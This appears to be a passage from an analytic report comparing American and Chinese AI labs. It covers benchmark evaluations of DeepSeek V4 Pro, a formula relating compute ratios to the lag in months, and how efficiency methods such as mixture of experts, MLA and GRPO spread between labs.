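DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with benchmark results close to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On 1 May CAISI published its own evaluation and concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

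DeepSeek's own estimate fell between the two estimates. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), placed the model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about three to six months behind the state of the art. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, which DeepSeek itself interpreted more modestly.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks. The table shows seven of them and the overall ratings. The other two were mathematics contests on which all three models scored at least 94%.

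| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems at expert level | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
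| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| CAISI rating | All five domains | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 Pro was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the first four tests and beat Opus 4.6 on two of them. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the last three tests, for which DeepSeek had not reported any results.

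CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept it private. It ran ARC-AGI-2 on a set of puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. Both are held-out tests, meaning that developers can't train on the questions. V4 Pro's poor results on them suggest that its public scores overstate its general ability, perhaps because DeepSeek trained it on problems similar to those in the public tests.

Another possible explanation is that GPQA-Diamond is now so easy for the best models that it can hardly separate them, which could hide a real gap near the top of the scale. But FrontierScience leaves more room for scores to differ, and V4 Pro did well there too, so it may be better at answering science questions than at long software jobs or unfamiliar puzzles.

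Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who follow open-weight models for the newsletter Interconnects, criticised the evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026). They argued that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 explained V4 Pro's very low rating. CAISI's weights make this plausible. Two of the five domains, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each among the nine, and PortBench made up half of another domain. If CAISI applied its weights to these nine tests alone, those three tests counted for half of the result.

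Brand and Lambert had a specific objection to each. CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score from those. This is a weakness, but British tests also found V4 Pro behind at hacking. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on 70 short tasks. It did worse on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

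PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check it. But keeping it private also keeps its questions out of training data, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scores, with margins of error, as 43.8 ± 5.4 for V4 Pro and 78.0 ± 2.6 for GPT-5.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard, so its numbers are hard to compare with published ones. But CAISI used the same method for every model in its table, so the scoring difference is a weak explanation for a 33-point gap.

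Brand and Lambert made a broader criticism of how CAISI and Epoch AI run models. Both organizations use a simple, standard program that lets the model issue commands until it finishes or runs out of tokens. Developers normally use richer tools such as Claude Code, and labs train their models to work with them. Brand and Lambert argued that a fair comparison would give each model the tools and prompts it works best with.

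Such choices can affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it used a prompt Z.ai had supplied for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It is less clear that standard tools put Chinese models at a disadvantage, since American labs also train their models for particular tools. Even Brand and Lambert disagreed about the true gap, with Brand thinking open models were closer to closed ones than Lambert did.

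They noted that the best open-weight models had stayed three to seven months behind closed ones on the ECI since R1. For 2026 alone, Epoch AI put the average at four months. V4 Pro probably lagged by three to seven months for most purposes. CAISI's eight-month estimate is more credible for long or unfamiliar tasks, which count heavily in its rating.

### Stanford's 2.7% gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported a much smaller gap. It stated that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026.

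The 2.7% is the difference between two Arena ratings, as a percentage of the lower one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, which is 39 points higher than the 1,464 of the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

Arena shows a user two answers to the same prompt without naming the models, and the user votes for the better one. Arena turns thousands of these votes into ratings like those in chess. Only the difference between two ratings predicts which model will win, and the zero point is arbitrary. With the same models and votes, adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the American percentage lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%.

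The gap in points is more informative. A model rated d points higher should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. For 39 points that is 56%, so users preferred the American model slightly more often than the Chinese one. In February 2025 R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model, so by this measure the gap had since grown, though it was still far smaller than in 2023.

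Arena measures the odds that users prefer an answer, while CAISI measures the odds of solving a task. Both scales use 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, but because they measure different things, the difference between Arena's 39 points and CAISI's 460 doesn't show that CAISI exaggerated. When two models answer an easy request well, users' votes will split almost evenly, however much the models differ on harder work. Stanford HAI found the top 15 models within about 46 points of one another.

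Voters may also favor answers for their style or length, although Stanford used ratings that Arena had adjusted for style. Stanford cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improved results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect how much a company has tuned its model to win votes.

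### Benchmark tuning, token use and model size

Labs can raise a score by training for the test. RL makes this easier, since a lab can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and reward the model for solving them. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that Chinese labs could keep up on any part of the Artificial Analysis index for which someone could build such tasks. The leading American labs pay very high prices for new training tasks and data, which the labs that follow them, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount.

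Lambert presumed that Chinese labs focused slightly more on benchmarks than American labs did, because they wanted to appear close behind. But he thought it naive to attribute their results only to tuning for benchmarks. Open models did very badly on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and surprisingly well on many others. In daily use, he found open models less robust, for example with long documents. American companies have been accused of the same tuning. In 2025, critics said Meta had used special versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings, though Meta disputed this.

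If Chinese labs tune more for public tests, measures built on those tests will understate the lag. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI is partly exposed to this problem.

Scores also leave out how much text a model writes to reach an answer. Evaluators usually set a token limit, which disadvantages a model that needs more text to solve the same problem. scaling01 judged that K3 still reasoned less efficiently than American models.

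But a token from a Chinese model often costs much less. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as V4 Pro ($12.50 versus $0.28). A user with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with V4 Pro, so comparing the models at equal token limits understates its value to some users.

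V4 Pro's cost advantage mostly disappears against a cheaper American model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar rating, on seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro was anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Model size is harder to compare because American labs keep it secret, but scaling01 inferred from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion, so if that estimate is right, Moonshot needed a model almost twice as large to beat Opus 4.8 on some tests. This is weak evidence about efficiency, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token (49 billion of 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro).

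Model size matters to Amodei's forecast because it affects how much compute a lab used to reach a given score. Two labs may tie on every benchmark even though one used several times as much compute as the other.

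## Why a shared technique leaves the lab with more compute ahead

The claim that a shared method keeps the richer lab in front comes from a simple model of how money turns into AI performance. Pilz and colleagues built it in two steps. A lab spends i dollars on compute, and the price-performance of its hardware, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys. The lab's algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

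p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a. Either way, the same budget now buys more performance.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In this model, Lin and Heim's two uses for a more efficient method are called the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more labs can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget achieves more. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up.

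Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which is about data. At the time, the investor Kai-Fu Lee was arguing that China had an advantage in AI partly because the world had entered an "Age of Data". Tucker and colleagues found that algorithms needing less data would help companies that had little of it, but would also help the company with the most, because each example becomes more informative. If everyone has the same algorithms, the ranking of the companies does not change.

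Pilz and colleagues illustrate the same point for compute with three groups: large investors who try to advance the frontier, smaller companies, and individuals or academics. Each group wants some "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. At first no one can afford to train a model with that capability. As efficiency improves, the large investors can afford it first, then the smaller companies, and finally the individuals and academics. By then the large investors have models far better than Capability X requires.

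Suppose the large investors in the example can spend $100 million, the smaller companies $10 million and the individuals $1 million, and a model with Capability X costs $200 million today. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the large investors reach Capability X after six months, the smaller companies after 26 months and the individuals after 46, a delay of 20 months for each tenfold drop in budget.

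The example makes three simplifying assumptions that don't hold for real labs: budgets stay fixed, every group gets each improvement at the same time, and no group can use a model that another group trained.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

The same reasoning gives the lag between two labs whose compute is growing. Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. L years ago, the leader had its present effective compute divided by G^L. The follower now has the leader's present effective compute divided by R. The lag is the value of L that makes these equal:

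G^L = R, so L = ln(R) / ln(G)

G, the yearly growth in effective compute, is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, G is 12. If R, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, is 10, the leader is about 11 months ahead. If the follower found an extra threefold gain in efficiency that the leader lacked, R would drop to 3.3 and the lag to about 6 months. If R were 20, the lag would be about 14 months.

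Because of the logarithms, even large changes in R have modest effects on the lead. Doubling the leader's advantage from 10 to 20 adds about three months. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 would require a 12-fold advantage at the low end and a 144-fold advantage at the high end.

The formula works for any curve that rises with effective compute, provided both labs follow the same curve. Diminishing returns therefore shrink the difference in scores but leave the lag in months unchanged.

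The lag also depends on the pace of progress. If G doubles to 24 while R stays at 10, the lag falls from 11 months to about 9. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, but the leader now covers that tenfold gap in less time. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the follower is catching up. If the lag holds steady while progress speeds up, the follower is falling further behind in capability.

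Progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. At the new pace, a model seven months behind the leader scores about 8 points lower, compared with 3.5 at the old pace.

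### The lag at current growth rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026).

Growth in efficiency is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates for pre-training, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. Its own best guess, including later training stages, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

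Multiplying fivefold compute growth by these figures makes G 15 with threefold efficiency growth and 50 with tenfold.

| Leader's advantage in effective compute (R) | Lag if G = 15 | Lag if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (tenfold, less a threefold gain by the follower) | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 9 months |

The logarithm also makes the lag less sensitive to efficiency. When R is 10, the lag is 12 months at the low end of Epoch AI's range for efficiency (twofold) and 5 months at the high end (50-fold).

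A G of 50 is probably too high for the leader. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek's V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubted that changes in architecture and algorithms could explain such a large gain, and attributed much of it to better data. Some of that data comes from stronger models, and this source helps followers more than the leader.

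Compute growth may not stay at fivefold a year either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 reversed the pattern in which each new GPT was far larger than the last. Epoch AI attributes about a third of compute growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and runs may stop getting longer after 2027. If the other two-thirds of the growth continued, compute would grow about threefold a year. With R at 10 and efficiency growing threefold a year, the lag would lengthen from 10 months to nearly 13, even though the leader's compute advantage had not grown.

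Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives two years only if effective compute grows 3.2-fold a year, which is slower than training compute alone has grown. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, the lead is 17 months, so the upper part of that range may not account for better methods.

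The AI Futures Project expected a lead of only three to six months through 2028, although it put American compute at five times China's. Its *Why America Wins* argues that American chips would stay divided among several companies while China pooled most of its own. The largest American project would then have 15–20% of the world's AI compute and the largest Chinese project 10%, making R only 1.5 to 2. With G at 15, that gives a lag of two to three months. Whether R compares countries or single projects affects the estimated lag more than the disputed rate of progress in methods does.

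These figures assume both sides grow at the same rate, but Pilz and colleagues observed that the biggest investors had raised their spending fastest. OpenAI, for example, reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, about 20 times the cost of GPT-3. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, with methods improving threefold for both, the leader's advantage would rise from R = 10 to about 16 after two years, and the lag would grow from 10 months to 12.

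### Sudden gains and the case of R1

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but a new kind of training can bring a sudden, large gain. Epoch AI estimated the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. With a gain that size, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's old level as soon as it adopts the method. After that, it trails the leader by at most the time since the leader adopted the method.

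R1 fits this description. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, and speculatively guessed 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. With that tenfold ratio, the formula predicts a lag of seven to ten months. But R1's ECI score of 139.7 falls between those of o1-mini, released in September 2024, and the full o1, released that December, so R1 was only one to four months behind.

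No American model had scored above 130 before September 2024, so any Chinese model that beat 130 in January 2025 was at most a little over four months behind, however little compute its developer had. These figures illustrate Amodei's "crossover point". A short lag just after a breakthrough is therefore weak evidence of who has more compute. The lag should grow back towards the formula's value as the leader scales up the new method.

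Open-weight models have since trailed by three to seven months on the ECI. If G is 15, that lag implies that the leaders have only two to five times as much effective compute. If the leaders really put ten times as much compute into their best models, either the followers must be getting extra efficiency from somewhere or another assumption in this calculation must be wrong.

### Performance ceilings

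Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has improved them little since. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect shrinks because a shared technique can no longer improve the leading lab's results much. The access effect continues because the technique still lets labs with less compute reach those results, so they catch up.

The frontier as a whole shows no sign of a ceiling as long as the best ECI scores keep rising. But individual tasks do have ceilings, and a Chinese model that is good enough for a task stays good enough when a better American model appears. Benchmarks also have ceilings of their own, because most become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

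Tucker and colleagues pointed out that a small difference near the top can still be valuable. Suppose an AI agent must complete 100 steps without a mistake. With a 2% chance of error at each step, it finishes 13% of the time, and with a 1% chance, 37% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two agents would score one percentage point apart. Pilz and colleagues add that small advantages bring large rewards in direct contests such as financial trading, where the value comes from beating an opponent.

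### Private methods

Labs do not all get new methods at the same time. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that leading labs were increasingly keeping their advances to themselves. Some leading labs also design their own chips or have partners that do, which may give them cheaper compute than their rivals can buy.

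Secrecy helps the leader, but a short delay in learning its methods adds little to the follower's lag. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the follower learns of each improvement three months late, the follower's methods are about 1.3 times less efficient. With G at 15, this adds just over a month to the lag, and a full year's delay would add about five months.

Epoch AI noted that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need to train a model with it, which might take about three months. A three-month lag may therefore be close to the minimum. Followers also have to use compute to find out which reported methods work.

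American labs can use shared methods too, and Epoch AI observed that if both sides benefit equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap."

### Released weights and gains for followers

A lab can avoid the cost of training a model by starting from another lab's weights. Pilz and colleagues gave the example of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. A lab that downloads the weights immediately catches up with that model. Stolen weights would have the same effect.

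This exception favors whoever is behind, but it does little to change the race between the two countries while the best American models stay closed. Chinese labs can build on one another's releases, and so can American companies outside the top few, but those releases don't include the weights of the leading American model.

Other gains are also easier for a trailing lab to get. Distillation is the clearest example, and can make a lab several times more efficient. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, warns that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities (the access effect) faster than they extend the frontier (the performance effect). A single number for effective compute would not show this difference.

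*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, estimates that the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about 60-fold a year, far faster than most estimates for pre-training. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could reproduce a capability about seven months later without adding chips. The estimate depends on the Artificial Analysis index, so tuning models for benchmarks may inflate it.

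### Data limits

More training compute is of little use to a lab that runs out of training data. Pilz and colleagues cited a projection that labs could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026. A shortage would limit the lab with the most compute first, giving its rivals time to close the gap.

How much this helps followers depends on whether labs can use compute to make good data. RL lets them do so to some extent, which favors the lab with more chips. A leader may also have private data from its users or be able to pay more for expert work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concluded that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. A slowdown that affected every lab equally would lower G and lengthen the lag in months without changing R.

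### Methods that work better at larger scale

So far this report has treated a compute multiplier as a single number, the same for a small lab and a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that for the most important methods, the multiplier varies with the amount of compute used. They trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM, standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. They also removed newer components from the Transformer to measure each one's contribution.

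Most of the components saved less than half the compute, and their benefit hardly changed with scale. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold in one of 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's account of the results. On that trend, a lab with ten times the compute gains about 2.6 times as much from switching to the Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the much larger training runs of 2023. They estimated that methods introduced since 2012 had made training about 3,360 times more efficient at that scale. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. They concluded that labs with large compute budgets gain more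 from new algorithms than labs with small ones.

Sharing a technique such as the Transformer favors the lab with more compute, though in capability more than in months. Once both labs use it, their models improve faster as compute grows, but the follower still needs the same time to reach the leader's earlier compute. The same lag therefore produces a larger difference in performance. The lag grows only if the lab with less compute adopts the method late, which could easily happen if the method looks unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn of this difficulty.

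There is little evidence at the scale at which American and Chinese labs train their models. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected to projecting the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Chinese labs also already train at scales where the Transformer's advantage is enormous, so it matters more to them whether newer methods, such as large-scale RL, also give a larger advantage with more compute. The study doesn't cover methods introduced after 2023.

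Data improvements such as better filtering may even favor the lab with less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suggested that careful filtering might matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text.

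The researchers also thought their measurements undervalued the training techniques. Many changes to model design were useful mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a problem that small runs don't have. A Chinese lab can read about such a change the day it appears, but it gets the full benefit only when it has enough chips for a run that large.

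## How efficiency methods spread between American and Chinese labs

The forecast's first premise is that efficient training methods reach labs in both countries fairly quickly. DeepSeek's models are a good test of this because DeepSeek has explained in detail how it built them, and several Western developers have since published reports that show which of the same methods they use. The five most important methods all build on Western research, and DeepSeek changed each one.

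### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts: attention, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token on its own. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

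A typical layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the router scores all 256, selects the eight with the highest scores and weights their outputs by those scores. Because each token uses only nine of these experts, V3 needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, even though V3 has more parameters. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama.

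If a router favors a few experts, the others learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Labs usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score, which the training program lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, so it doesn't distort their outputs.

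Google researchers trained mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek existed, most prominently GShard. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous and added a shared expert. Its models have also become sparser. Each token used 8.9% of the parameters in V2, 5.5% in V3 and 3.1% in V4 Pro.

### Multi-head latent attention

In each layer, a model's key-value cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. In a long conversation the cache takes up a lot of memory, and reading it can take longer than doing the arithmetic.

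DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in V2 in 2024 to shrink the key-value cache. The model multiplies each token's representation by a matrix to produce a much shorter "latent" vector. It stores only this vector and a few numbers that record the token's position, and it can recover the keys and values from the vector. The model learns the compression during training, including which information to keep.

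DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). At the same number per layer and two bytes per number, the key-value cache for V3's 61 layers takes about 70 kilobytes per token, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues give. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token. The cache for a 100,000-token document therefore takes about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama.

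### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token at each position in a text. With multi-token prediction (MTP), it also predicts tokens further ahead, so it learns more from the same text. In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published a version that uses separate output layers to predict several future tokens in parallel. DeepSeek's version predicts them in sequence, using a small extra module that builds on the main model's internal representations.

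Developers can remove the module after training or keep it to make the model write faster. If kept, it guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess while making its next prediction. In DeepSeek's own service, 80% to 90% of these guesses were right, so each step produced 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average. This fits the 1.8-fold speedup that DeepSeek measured.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

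Labs have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. Using an 8-bit format called FP8 instead halves the memory the numbers take and can double the speed of multiplying them. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so if a large block of numbers contains one extreme value, scaling the block to fit that value leaves too little precision for the rest.

DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an extreme value would reduce precision only in its own group. It used groups of 128 for the numbers that pass between layers and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights. It also found that H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to more precise registers after every 128 values. DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the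 router, in higher precision.

In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and other researchers had tested it. But according to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first open large model trained this way.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduces the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs. The standard method was PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out, then compares the actual result with that estimate. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because a language model usually receives its reward only at the end of an answer.

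*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes the value model and uses the average reward of a group of answers in place of its estimate. An answer's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, as in the earlier example from R1.

To update the model, the program calculates the ratio ρ between each token's probability under the new parameters and its probability under the old ones. It then maximises the average of

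min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1, so the model gains nothing by making a good answer much more likely in a single update. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference version of itself. DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, where it raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

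Other labs soon improved on this version. In *DAPO* (2025), ByteDance and its academic partners trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, and the model scored only 30% on AIME 2024. It scored 50% after they made several changes, such as discarding questions on which every answer earned the same reward.

### Western models that use these methods

Four Western developers outside the leading group have documented their use of these methods:

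- Nvidia, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).
- The French company Mistral AI, in *Magistral* (2025), *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).
- The American non-profit Ai2, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and *Olmo 3* (2025).
- Cursor, an American company that makes coding tools, in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Method | Earlier Western work | DeepSeek's version | Later Western models |
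|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of many small experts | GShard (Google) | V2 and V3, 2024 | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) |
| MLA | Attention heads that share keys and values (Google) | V2, 2024 | Probably Mistral Large 3 |
| MTP | Gloeckle and colleagues (Meta) | V3, December 2024 | Nemotron 3 (December 2025), Composer 2 (March 2026) |
| Low-precision training | Nvidia's software and academic work | V3, December 2024 | Composer 2 (8-bit), Nemotron 3 Ultra (mostly 4-bit) |
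| GRPO | PPO (OpenAI) | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | OLMo 2 32B (March 2025), Magistral (June 2025), Olmo 3 (late 2025), Ministral 3 (January 2026), Composer 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra |

GRPO has the most documented users, but they did not adopt it immediately. Ai2 switched to GRPO for its 32-billion-parameter model 13 months after DeepSeek published the method, and only two months after R1 came out. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes that V3's design also gained wide attention and adoption only after R1. Labs seem to want to see a strong model that uses a published method before they adopt it themselves.

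Later improvements spread faster. Mistral's Magistral built on DAPO only three months after DAPO was published. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation can distort training, and both Ai2 and Cursor adopted their correction, which drops the division. With the division, if all 16 answers to a question are correct but one loses 0.01 points for poor style, that answer's advantage is −3.9, the same as if it were the only wrong answer.

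Multi-token prediction (MTP) spread from America to China and back, and Nvidia credits both Meta's researchers and DeepSeek. In a trial on a model with 8 billion active parameters, Nvidia found that MTP raised benchmark scores by about 2.4% on average. It then changed the method so that one set of parameters predicts several tokens ahead. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) shows that the main model accepted longer runs of predicted tokens than DeepSeek-R1 did. Nvidia has published the weights, training data and recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so Chinese labs can now copy from Nvidia.

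MLA has spread less. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* reports that 96 of 138 models use the older approach of sharing keys and values between attention heads, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, Meta's Llama 4 and Olmo 3. Nvidia reduced the cache by replacing many of its attention layers with a design called Mamba. Low adoption therefore doesn't mean that MLA failed to reach Western labs, since they may know about it and prefer another solution.

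Mistral Large 3 is probably an exception. A specification sheet from ApX, a third party, lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a compressed vector of 512 numbers in the cache, which suggests a design very close to V3's. But it isn't an exact copy. Nvidia notes that it has about half as many experts per layer as R1, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* states that the company trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

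The spread of low-precision training is harder to trace. Cursor trained Composer 2 in an 8-bit format that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support directly. The format scales numbers in small groups, as DeepSeek did when training V3, but Nvidia had announced the format before V3 came out. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens, and its training error stayed within about 0.4% of the error with 16-bit numbers. These methods depend on the newer chips, so a lab without those chips gains less from them. This is one way American labs could benefit much more than Chinese labs from shared methods, contrary to the second premise.

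A developer can also adopt many of a Chinese lab's methods at once by starting from its weights. Cursor compared several base models in internal tests and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2. It continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then used RL on realistic programming tasks. It had tested part of this process on a smaller Qwen model. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a software repair test, and Cursor describes this result as comparable to those of the best systems. The legal AI company Harvey has started to build on Kimi K3, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Nvidia used models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba to write much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data.

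### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models spread from America to China much faster. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Around the same time, three other Chinese labs announced models that they claimed matched or beat o1 on key benchmarks, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. By May 2025, Anthropic, Google, ByteDance and Alibaba also had reasoning models.

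DeepSeek had published its own algorithm, GRPO, seven months before OpenAI's o1 appeared, so it did not need OpenAI's. But it may have learned something more valuable from o1, namely that large-scale RL was worth the effort. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab achieves something and others realise they can too, then put far more effort into it. Secrecy does little to prevent this, since a company can't sell a new capability without revealing that it exists.

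Release dates make the copying look slightly faster than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. But the labs that copied it may also have known how to build such a model long before they released one. Ho had heard a rumor, which he found plausible, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Labs that knew reasoning models were possible still had to find a recipe that worked. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses as a case study, described two failed attempts. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and the other searched through many possible continuations, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had done with moves in Go. By publishing these failures along with its successful recipe, DeepSeek gave its competitors help it had not received from OpenAI and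 spared them from repeating the failed attempts.

### AlphaFold 2 and the cost of copying

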